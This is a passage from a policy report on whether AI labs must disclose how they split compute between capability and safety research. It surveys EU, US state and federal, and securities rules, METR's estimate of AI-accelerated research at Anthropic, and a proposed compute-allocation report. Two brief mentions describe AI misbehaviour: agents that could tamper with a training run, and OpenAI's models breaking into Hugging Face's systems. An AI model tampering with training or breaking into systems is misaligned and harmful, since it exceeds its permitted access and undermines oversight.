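The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used to train the model, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for this documentation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the office has also been able to evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Under Article 101, the office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying misleading information. The Act may still apply to a model that a lab keeps in-house, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

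The code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) goes further than the Act by covering resources inside the company. Measure 8.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have their management bodies oversee the staff, money, access to information and "computational resources" given to people responsible for managing systemic risk. An appendix adds that the teams evaluating a model must have "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long test runs, parallel tests and repeats.

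Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring labs to give safety teams chips, but it doesn't specify an amount. Resources must be "appropriate" for the risks, and the code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A lab that tolerates more risk could argue that it needs fewer chips to manage it.

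Measure 8.2 also covers only part of what most people would call safety research. Suppose a lab with 100,000 chips gives 1,000 to the teams that evaluate its models and 5,000 to research on controlling much more capable future models. If the lab cut all 5,000, it could still say that everyone responsible for managing the risks of its present models had enough compute. The Superalignment team that OpenAI closed in 2024 worked mostly on controlling future models.

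Signatories must describe in their safety frameworks how they divide responsibility for risk, and give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months unless little has changed. They can do all of this without disclosing how they divided their chips among teams, or how many their evaluators used.

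Article 91 of the Act lets the AI Office request any additional information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying, and a signatory's evaluation budget seems to qualify. The office would have a weaker case for demanding a developer's full compute split, since neither the Act nor the code sets a standard for how much compute should go to capability research or to serving customers.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that labs don't have to disclose their safety judgements, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. This is less true of signatories to the code, who must keep track of "key decisions" in assessing and reducing systemic risk and provide that information on request. A decision to halve an evaluation team's compute shortly before a release would probably count. But the office would have to know to ask for the record, and would usually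 see it after the event.

More guidance could strengthen Measure 8.2. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the relevant part of the code, but concentrates on who should hold each responsibility, which it finds most in need of clarification. Signing the code is also optional, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Developers may show that they comply with the Act by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

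### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

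SB 53 covers models that a lab uses only internally, which matters because a lab may have its newest model doing research for months before customers see it. The lab must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the lab sets. Because the summary is about risk, a lab might report that its AI agents could tamper with a training run without saying whether those agents used 1% of its research compute or half.

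SB 53 also requires a company to comply with its own published framework, so a lab that wrote a minimum share of compute for safety into that document would turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. OpenAI made its 2023 promise in a blog post, before the law existed. But labs don't have to include such a minimum, and one that did could later remove it as long as it published the change and its reasons. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, or about what Anthropic's compute cost every thirteen minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

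*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California is still working out how to apply the law, and that its choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended version tracks California's law in many respects (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026) and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

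The amendment removed the only part of the RAISE Act that depended on a company's total training compute. The original version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. The new test uses revenue instead, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The original test would have required a lab near the spending threshold to add up its training costs across several models, but not to break them down by purpose.

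The final law also does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law still requires labs to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident report might reveal that a monitoring team had too few chips, but only after something had gone wrong.

### The federal government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Officials would have learned how much compute a company had at each large site but not how the company used it. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the information every quarter, but President Trump rescinded the order in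 January 2025, before the rule was final.

By December 2026, the federal government was paying attention to models shortly before their release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, which labs would presumably consider when deciding whether to volunteer.

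Access to a finished model lets officials test what it can do, but it doesn't show them how much compute the lab spent on safety or what share of its chips is already working on the next model. Officials could ask for those figures too, but the public wouldn't know. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in November that the administration would not disclose details of the testing arrangement. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

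Congress is considering three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

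The main powers that Hashim and colleagues describe don't include a duty to report compute allocation, though the bills could still contain a narrower clause. The SAFE AI Act looks the most likely to produce this data in practice. A regulator that limits the growth of capabilities needs some way to measure the research behind it, and evaluators working inside a lab would be well placed to see its compute records. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could approve or reject a model without seeing the lab's wider compute budget.

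Anthropic's recommendations to lawmakers also focus on models. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes published risk reports, reviews by independent evaluators and a government power to block dangerous releases. The rules would apply to models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI R&D spending. The government would therefore need to know whether a company's R&D spending exceeded the threshold, but Anthropic's summary doesn't propose reporting how that spending divides between capability and safety. Three months later, Anthropic published its estimate of safety's share of R&D compute, though no law required it to.

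### Securities disclosure

A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a registration statement, then quarterly and annual accounts. The accounts sort costs mainly by function. For an AI lab, compute that serves paying customers generally belongs in cost of revenue, and compute for developing models belongs in research and development. These categories made it possible to set bounds on estimates of how Anthropic divides its compute.

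Safety research has no separate line on a lab's income statement because US accounting rules require only a total for R&D. Suppose a lab spends $7 billion on research compute, of which $400 million goes to safety. If it doubles the safety budget by taking $400 million from capability research, or cuts the safety budget to zero and gives the money to capability research, its income statement doesn't change. To report safety research separately, accountants would also need a definition of it, and researchers disagree about what counts.

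Large technology companies can reveal even less than a specialised lab. Alphabet, for example, has reported the shared costs of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", which also includes other corporate costs, so readers can't tell how much it spent on Google DeepMind's chips, let alone on its safety teams.

A new accounting rule will require listed companies to divide their main expense lines into items such as staff pay and depreciation, starting with their 2027 annual reports. Depreciation will give a rough idea of what a lab's own chips cost it, but the rule has no required category for rented compute, and labs rent a great deal of it. The rule also doesn't require companies to divide research spending by purpose.

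Companies must also disclose the significant expenses of each business segment that they regularly report to their top decision-maker, usually the chief executive. Anthropic has said that it assesses its compute as a total and not by workload. If its chief executive regularly received a dollar figure for safety compute, the company might have to consider whether that expense was significant enough to publish. At the rate estimated for the third quarter, the figure would be $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion a year, a large sum but less than a twentieth of the compute bill. The rule gives a company that wants to keep the figure secret a reason not to prepare it, which would leave its managers and directors less informed too.

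Securities law imposes stronger liability for false statements than the state AI laws do. Investors who buy shares under a registration statement can sue the company over a material error without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. For later statements, investors usually have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them and that this caused them a loss. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the periodic reports and can go to prison for wilfully certifying a false one.

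But a lab that says nothing about its safety compute takes little legal risk. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, only if the omission makes another statement misleading. A lab that publishes a share of 6% could face a claim if the true figure was 2% and the difference mattered to investors. Vague statements such as "we are committed to safety" rarely lead to liability, so labs tend to have a legal incentive to be vague.

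Securities law gives public companies extra protection for promises about the future if they attach meaningful warnings that things may turn out differently. If a listed company had made OpenAI's 20% pledge with such warnings, its shareholders would probably have found it hard to sue. They might not have wanted to sue anyway, because moving chips from safety research to products could raise profits. Securities law punishes a lie about safety mainly when the lie costs investors money, and the people put at risk by moving the chips might own no shares.

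The government also doesn't check the numbers before the public relies on them. Anthropic's registration statement carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has not judged its accuracy or adequacy. The SEC can investigate and bring cases afterwards. Labs that stay private don't publish regular accounts, although the anti-fraud rules still apply when they sell shares to private investors.

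### The routes compared

| Route | Who receives the information | How often | What it shows about compute | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | On request | Operations and time used to train one model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | At release, then at least every six months for the most capable models if they change | Signatories must resource their risk managers, but need not report an amount | None of its own, but fines apply if the company breaks the Act |
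| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services and the public | About every three months for internal use, and with each new model | No figures required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State regulator and the public | Incidents within 72 hours | No split required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| US voluntary framework | Federal government | Before a release | Not public | Not public |
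| US securities law | Investors and the public | Every quarter and year | Dollars by accounting category for the whole company | Damages, SEC penalties and, for wilful fraud, prison |

Even combined, these disclosures would not show the full split of a lab's computing power. An EU official could learn how much computing power one model took to train, and an investor could learn roughly how much the whole company spent on research, but neither would learn how much of that research was about safety. They would learn that only if a new rule required labs to disclose it or a lab chose to publish it.

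### Would public figures help rivals?

The main commercial argument against such a duty is that competitors would read the reports too. If a lab's weekly figures showed research rising from 60% to 75% of its compute, rivals might guess that a large training run had begun. A fall some weeks later would suggest that a new model was coming. Rivals could also combine the share of compute used to serve customers with the lab's revenue to estimate how much it earns on each unit of compute and how far it could afford to cut its prices.

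Labs might also react to each other's numbers in ways that made safety worse. A company that saw a rival move chips into capability research could decide to do the same, so labs could copy low safety figures as easily as high ones.

These are good reasons to keep detailed, up-to-date figures private, but they don't justify withholding them from regulators, who already receive sensitive information from AI companies in confidence. The AI Office gets model reports without commercial redactions, while signatories' published versions can leave out commercial secrets. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what labs send to the office. In California, companies submit their summaries of internal-use risks confidentially, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature. A regulator could receive compute figures in the same way.

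Confidential reporting works only if the regulator has the staff to understand the reports and is willing to act on them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports. Because the reports to regulators are confidential, the public could not tell if a regulator received a lab's compute figures and did nothing.

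Secrecy would be a greater obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. If several labs agreed to cut their capability research, each would need evidence that its rivals were doing so. A trusted regulator or auditor could confirm that each lab had stayed within its limit, so the labs wouldn't need to see one another's raw records.

The commercial argument is much weaker for old and coarse figures. Anthropic's prospectus already let readers estimate how its compute spending for the first half of 2026 was split between paying customers and everything else. Labs add computing power so quickly that rivals can learn little from a half-year average about what a lab will release next month. Splitting the research part of such a figure into capability and safety would help competitors little more, and it would give the public information that no current law requires a lab to disclose.

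## What does the research share reveal about the pace of AI progress?

A lab's research share, the part of its compute that goes to R&D, is a rough guide to how fast its models are improving, but an overseer can't tell from it how many chips that share represents or how much the researchers get out of each one. In November 2026, for example, outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. Tadepalli replied that much of it came from the chips.

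### How researchers and chips combine

Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, combines research labour, whether human or AI, with the compute that runs the experiments:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

The formula gives the rate of software progress, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

If a lab halves its R&D compute and keeps the same labour, its pace of progress falls to 0.5^0.45, or about 73% of what it was. The pace falls by less than half, presumably because researchers would drop the least promising experiments first. The lab could return to its old pace with 76% more labour.

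Greenblatt set out the formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and measures labour by speed. AI that makes labour four times as productive is worth as much as having every employee code, think and hold meetings four times faster. Hiring four times as many people would add much less.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. Halving R&D compute would leave 81% of the pace in the first case and 62% in the second. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and it ignores that ideas tend to get harder to find. It also assumes that extra labour can always make up for lost compute. If labour is a weaker substitute than the formula assumes, halving compute would slow progress more.

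Software is also only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If a lab halved the compute for experiments while its training runs kept growing on schedule, software progress would fall to 73% of its old pace, but overall progress would fall only to about 82%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal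 data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

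That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

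Progress may also have been unusually slow during METR's baseline period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up, apparently because of the reasoning models that arrived in 2024. These models work through intermediate steps before answering, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's baseline includes some months before that change. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

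METR's team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The team called this guess substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't fully assess it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

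In informal polls, employees also said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, up from a median of about 4 times in an Anthropic survey in March. METR gave the polls little weight. A researcher who can program an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips to run it.

Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so anyone looking only at released models would have seen less of the change.

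### How much of the speed-up came from chips?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But training compute is only part of R&D compute. Tadepalli's reply is about the rest, which includes experiments that a lab can expand without making its training runs larger.

Greenblatt starts with a lab's incentive to add research chips when AI makes its researchers more productive. In his formula, the value of one more chip depends on the ratio of labour to chips already in use. If AI doubles what researchers can do, an extra chip becomes 46% more useful. If each extra chip costs the same as the last, the lab should keep adding them until the ratio is back where it started, which means doubling its R&D compute.

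Doubling labour with the same compute would make progress 46% faster, and doubling both would make it 100% faster. AI therefore contributes a factor of 1.46 and chips a factor of 1.37, which multiply to 2. Dividing the credit in proportion to the exponents gives AI 55% and chips 45%. Tadepalli applies this division to METR's 80%, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. That attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to chips and 20% to other causes.

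The argument's weak point is that it infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives. Barlark reports that METR made only two statements about R&D compute, the one about training runs and another that experiment compute was unlikely to become a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months. Neither statement gives the growth in R&D compute. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

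The public figures allow a crude test. Anthropic's compute bill grew nearly fourfold in the year to mid-2026, but Josh You finds that it had grown at about that rate since 2023, so total spending shows no obvious surge. The share not used to serve paying customers rose from at least 62% in 2025 to at least 73% in early 2026. If research's share grew in proportion, research had about 18% more compute than it would have had at the old share. Greenblatt's formula, applied to that increase and a doubling of researchers' productivity, attributes about 84% of their joint contribution to AI and 16% to the chips.

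This test only slightly favours METR. The shares are only lower limits, and they cover more than research. The fourfold growth may also have depended on AI's help, without which Anthropic might have had weaker models, less revenue and less money for chips.

Tadepalli also assumes that each additional chip costs the same, which he acknowledges is probably false. A lab has to buy extra research compute or take it from training runs and customers. For Anthropic, short-term capacity carried a premium, and chips that served paying customers earned a good deal of money. The more steeply the cost rises, the fewer chips a lab will add and the more of the credit goes to AI. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share of the credit returns to 80% only if the cost of an extra chip rises about 2.5-fold each time R&D compute doubles. If labour and compute depend on each other more than the formula assumes,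 AI's share stays below 75% even when that cost rises fourfold.

Anthropic might have been slow to move its chips. Tadepalli calculates that for AI to get 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. He finds this hard to believe of a lab that must think about its compute constantly. OpenAI ranks its projects every month or two, which suggests he is right that labs pay close attention to compute, although long contracts and scarce supply could still slow them down.

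The claim that AI accounts for "under half" of the acceleration depends on the exponents, though Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula. With a labour exponent of 0.7, which Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, AI accounts for 56% of the acceleration. With 0.3, it accounts for 24%. AI's part is below half only if the labour exponent is under 0.625. Tadepalli defends the lower values by noting that labs spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, the labour exponent is below 0.55. That is reasonable evidence, but it assumes that labs divide their budgets well while AI is changing what each input is worth.

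Part of the disagreement is only about what to attribute to AI. If Anthropic added chips because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips. METR may have attributed both to AI, which is Tadepalli's most charitable reading. In that case, METR and Tadepalli could agree on everything that happened inside Anthropic and still report 80% and 44%.

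Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes between progress sped up by AI and progress sped up by more compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Tadepalli's figures make it less clear that the second condition is met, unless chips that Anthropic added because of AI count as AI's effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already passed the company's early warning threshold,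 but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

The answer also affects how much help researchers must already be getting from AI. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to be about 5.3 times as productive to achieve this without extra R&D compute. Cotra uses slightly different weights, allows for ideas getting harder to find, and gets roughly 10 times. If R&D compute grew in step with labour, 2.5 times as much of each would be enough. So on Tadepalli's account, AI has transformed researchers' work less, and further acceleration depends more on the supply of chips.

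### Small training runs, expensive research

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

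These statements are consistent if training compute is counted separately from research compute. A lab can train a strong model with little compute because it has already run the experiments that found the efficient method. If a lab with a million H100-equivalents trained ten models in a year, using 10^26 operations for each, the training would take only about 13% of its computing power. Anthropic hasn't published the share of its compute that goes to training runs like these, but a low share would be consistent with what Denain and Wu found at three other labs.

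Kaplan's account therefore supports METR on one point and Tadepalli on another. If most of the year's models needed relatively little training compute, larger training runs are unlikely to have caused the acceleration. But if compute is the main resource for finding better algorithms, a lab could speed up by running more experiments. Anthropic had written in June that research progress at large scale depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly.

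Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that many of the models used far less than 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. But one reader there points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Anthropic has not given a figure for each model.

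backslashN sees this as bad news for any agreement that relies on watching large clusters, since a smaller, unwatched one might soon be able to train a dangerous model. At 25% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could do 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Such a cluster would have less than a tenth of the computing power Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Its developer would still need to know Anthropic's methods, and finding them independently could take far more computing than using them. But methods can leak, and other labs can rediscover them. Watching research compute could help an overseer see where new methods are likely to come from, but it would do much less to stop others from using them.

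### What a rising share could mean

Suppose a lab with 100,000 chips uses 60% of them for R&D. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to four changes the lab might make over a year. It keeps labour constant and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Change over the year | Research share | R&D chips | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves chips from customers to research | 60% to 75% | 60,000 to 75,000 | Up 11% |
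| Quadruples its fleet and keeps the same split | Stays at 60% | 60,000 to 240,000 | Up 87% |
| Quadruples its fleet and favours customers | 60% to 45% | 60,000 to 180,000 | Up 64% |
| Leases out a third of its fleet, mostly chips that served customers | 60% to 75% | 60,000 to 50,000 | Down 8% |

Growth in the fleet can easily outweigh a change in the share. An overseer who saw only the percentages would wrongly conclude that the third lab was slowing down and the fourth was speeding up. The leasing case is plausible, since SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in 2026. An overseer who also saw the total could calculate the number of research chips and avoid these mistakes.

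More research chips don't always mean that progress is speeding up. Cotra explains that each new improvement in methods takes more work to find than the last, so a lab has to keep adding labour and compute just to hold its pace. If a lab's R&D compute had quadrupled every year while progress stayed steady, another quadrupling would suggest that progress was continuing at the same pace. A change in the growth rate of compute would be worth investigating. For the same reason, Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending doesn't by itself support Tadepalli's position.

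A count of chips would miss improvements in the efficiency of experiments. If a lab learned to get the same answers from half the computing, its R&D compute would in effect double, and by the formula progress would be about 37% faster. AI is already good at some of this work. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Gains are probably much smaller for a lab's largest jobs, because engineers have already tuned that code. But even a modest gain across all experiments could matter more than a change of several percentage points in the research share.

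Ideas that a lab takes from rivals are even harder to see in compute figures. If a follower can skip many of the leaders' experiments, as Denain and Wu suggest, its models could improve quickly while its research share stayed low or even fell. Anthropic evidently takes this possibility seriously, because it said the redactions in METR's report were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. If a lab's discoveries spread quickly, its research compute is a poor guide to the pace of the whole industry. An overseer would need figures for several labs and would have to expect followers to make more progress per chip than leaders.

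When a lab's chip fleet isn't shrinking, a rising research share shows that managers expect an extra chip to be worth more in research than in serving customers, or that customers need fewer chips than before. If Tadepalli is right about incentives, it may also be an early sign that AI has made researchers more productive, since the lab would want more chips for them to use. This sign could appear months before any public model reflects the gain. The charts Kaplan published include three models, from August, September and November 2026, that were still unreleased in early December. 机器之心 reports that the November model was well ahead of Anthropic's best public model.

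An overseer could narrow down the explanations by comparing research compute with measurements of the models. One such measurement is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins; lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of pretraining loss in November, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. If a lab's loss fell faster than before while its research and training compute stayed on trend, more chips would be an unlikely cause, and the overseer could ask about AI's help, more efficient experiments or borrowed ideas. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a lab could make rapid progress there without any change in its loss trend.

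## What would a compute allocation report contain?

A lab would report its compute allocation by logging every job on its chips, converting the chips to a common unit, sorting the jobs by purpose and publishing the totals. Dean and Larsen set out these steps in November 2026, in their design for the verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD) that Lifland had proposed a week earlier. Most of the work is bookkeeping, but the hardest step is separating safety research from capability research, because many projects do both and a lab will often prefer to call them safety. A simpler proposal from December would avoid this problem by having labs publish only the compute they used to train each model.

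Dean and Larsen are "not very confident in any given detail" of their design, which they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

### Logging every job

The lab would start with a database that accounts for every chip-hour it uses. Each entry would give the job's chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The rest of the entry would depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What it used | Links to other work |
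|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens and, where the lab may keep it, the transcript | Whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | An internal access key | The same as for customers | Whether the exchange feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
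| Monitoring | The monitor's owner | The same as for customers | The work it monitors |

For example, one entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log is for a research job that used 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. The entry includes the names of the job's training script and dataset, and a person or an AI classifier could open those files to find out what the job did.

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to improve a training method. The agent might use 50 chip-hours to write the code and then launch experiments that use 10,000. Without the links, the 50 hours could look like ordinary office use of a model, and readers couldn't tell from the experiments' entries whose request led to them or why they were run.

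Some entries would have no transcript, because some business customers insist that the lab keep none of their text, an arrangement called zero data retention. For these entries, the lab could log only details such as the account, the model and the number of tokens, so someone would have to classify the compute without seeing what the model wrote.

Labs presumably already have much of this information, since they need it to schedule jobs and bill customers. Collecting it in one place would still be a change for Anthropic, which assesses its compute only as a total.

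### From chip-hours to percentages

The lab would next convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. At Epoch AI's ratio of about 2.5, the training job in the sample log would come to 240,000 H100-equivalent hours.

The ratio used to convert hours on one chip to hours on another can change safety's reported share. Suppose that over two weeks a lab's capability teams use 90,000 hours on GB200s and its safety team uses 10,000 hours on H100s. If each GB200 hour counts as 2.5 H100 hours, safety gets 4.3% of the total. If it counts as 2, safety gets 5.3%. The lab could defend either ratio, because the GB200's speed advantage depends on the job. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their conversion ratios so that readers who disagree can redo the calculation. A lab that changes its ratios should also restate its earlier reports, or readers might mistake the effect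 of the new ratios for a change in effort.

Idle chips have no job to log, so the report needs a separate estimate of their hours. The natural method is to subtract the logged hours from the hours all the lab's chips could have run. This works only if the list of chips is complete.

A large delivery of chips can distort the percentages, because Dean and Larsen count new racks as idle until they are in use. For example, a lab might have 100 units of compute, with 64 used for capability research and 7 idle. If it receives 20 more units and hasn't switched them on, capability research's share of the total falls from 64% to 53%, even though it uses as many chips as before. Its share of the chips in use stays at 69%. Reporting both figures would prevent this confusion.

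### What the lab would publish

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented breakdown that describes no real lab:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer exchanges that feed into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

They define the 2% as part of the compute that serves customers. But the figures add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%, which would bring the total compute for serving customers to 21%. They also give 66% as the lab's total for capability research, so they evidently add the 2% to the 64%.

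Internal use of models has no row of its own. Dean and Larsen call internal use "safety" if it doesn't significantly benefit capabilities. Read literally, this would count a finance department's use of a model to check an invoice as safety work. Their label for the research row, "non-capabilities R&D", is more accurate, because research can fail to advance capabilities without improving safety. A study of how customers use a chatbot at work, for example, might do neither. The 4% is therefore an upper limit on safety research under Dean and Larsen's rule.

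Along with the percentages, the lab would describe how it estimated them and how an independent auditor checked them. It would list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate its error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classified as other research.

Dean and Larsen would draw the sample in proportion to compute, so a project that used twice as many chip-hours would be twice as likely to be picked. Suppose a lab has 1,000 projects in this category, and one of them is a disguised capability project that uses a tenth of the category's compute. If every project were equally likely to be picked, a sample of 30 would include the disguised one only 3% of the time. Sampling by compute would include it about 96% of the time. Splitting it into 100 smaller projects wouldn't help the lab, because the sample would be just as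 likely to include at least one of them.

Small abuses would take longer to find. If the disguised work used only 2% of the category's compute, one report would have a 45% chance of including some of it. After six reports with fresh samples, about three months' worth, the chance would be 97%. But someone would still have to recognise the project from the lab's own description. The sample also wouldn't include any research the lab had hidden among its idle chips or its services to customers.

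Dean and Larsen suggest publishing every two weeks, which would show changes that a longer average would hide. If a lab cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 44% for two weeks, as it might during a pause like OpenAI's, the cut would be obvious in a two-week report but would lower a half-year average by only 1.5 percentage points. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification, so a lab that didn't want rivals to see such changes could give the two-week figures to an auditor or regulator and publish an average later.

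The report would also need legal force. Dean and Larsen would first make it part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. The second step matters because SB 53's penalties are tiny compared with a frontier lab's compute bill. They expect that a lab's chief executive and board would then have the figures checked thoroughly inside the company to make sure they weren't publishing anything false.

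### Three rules for separating safety from capability

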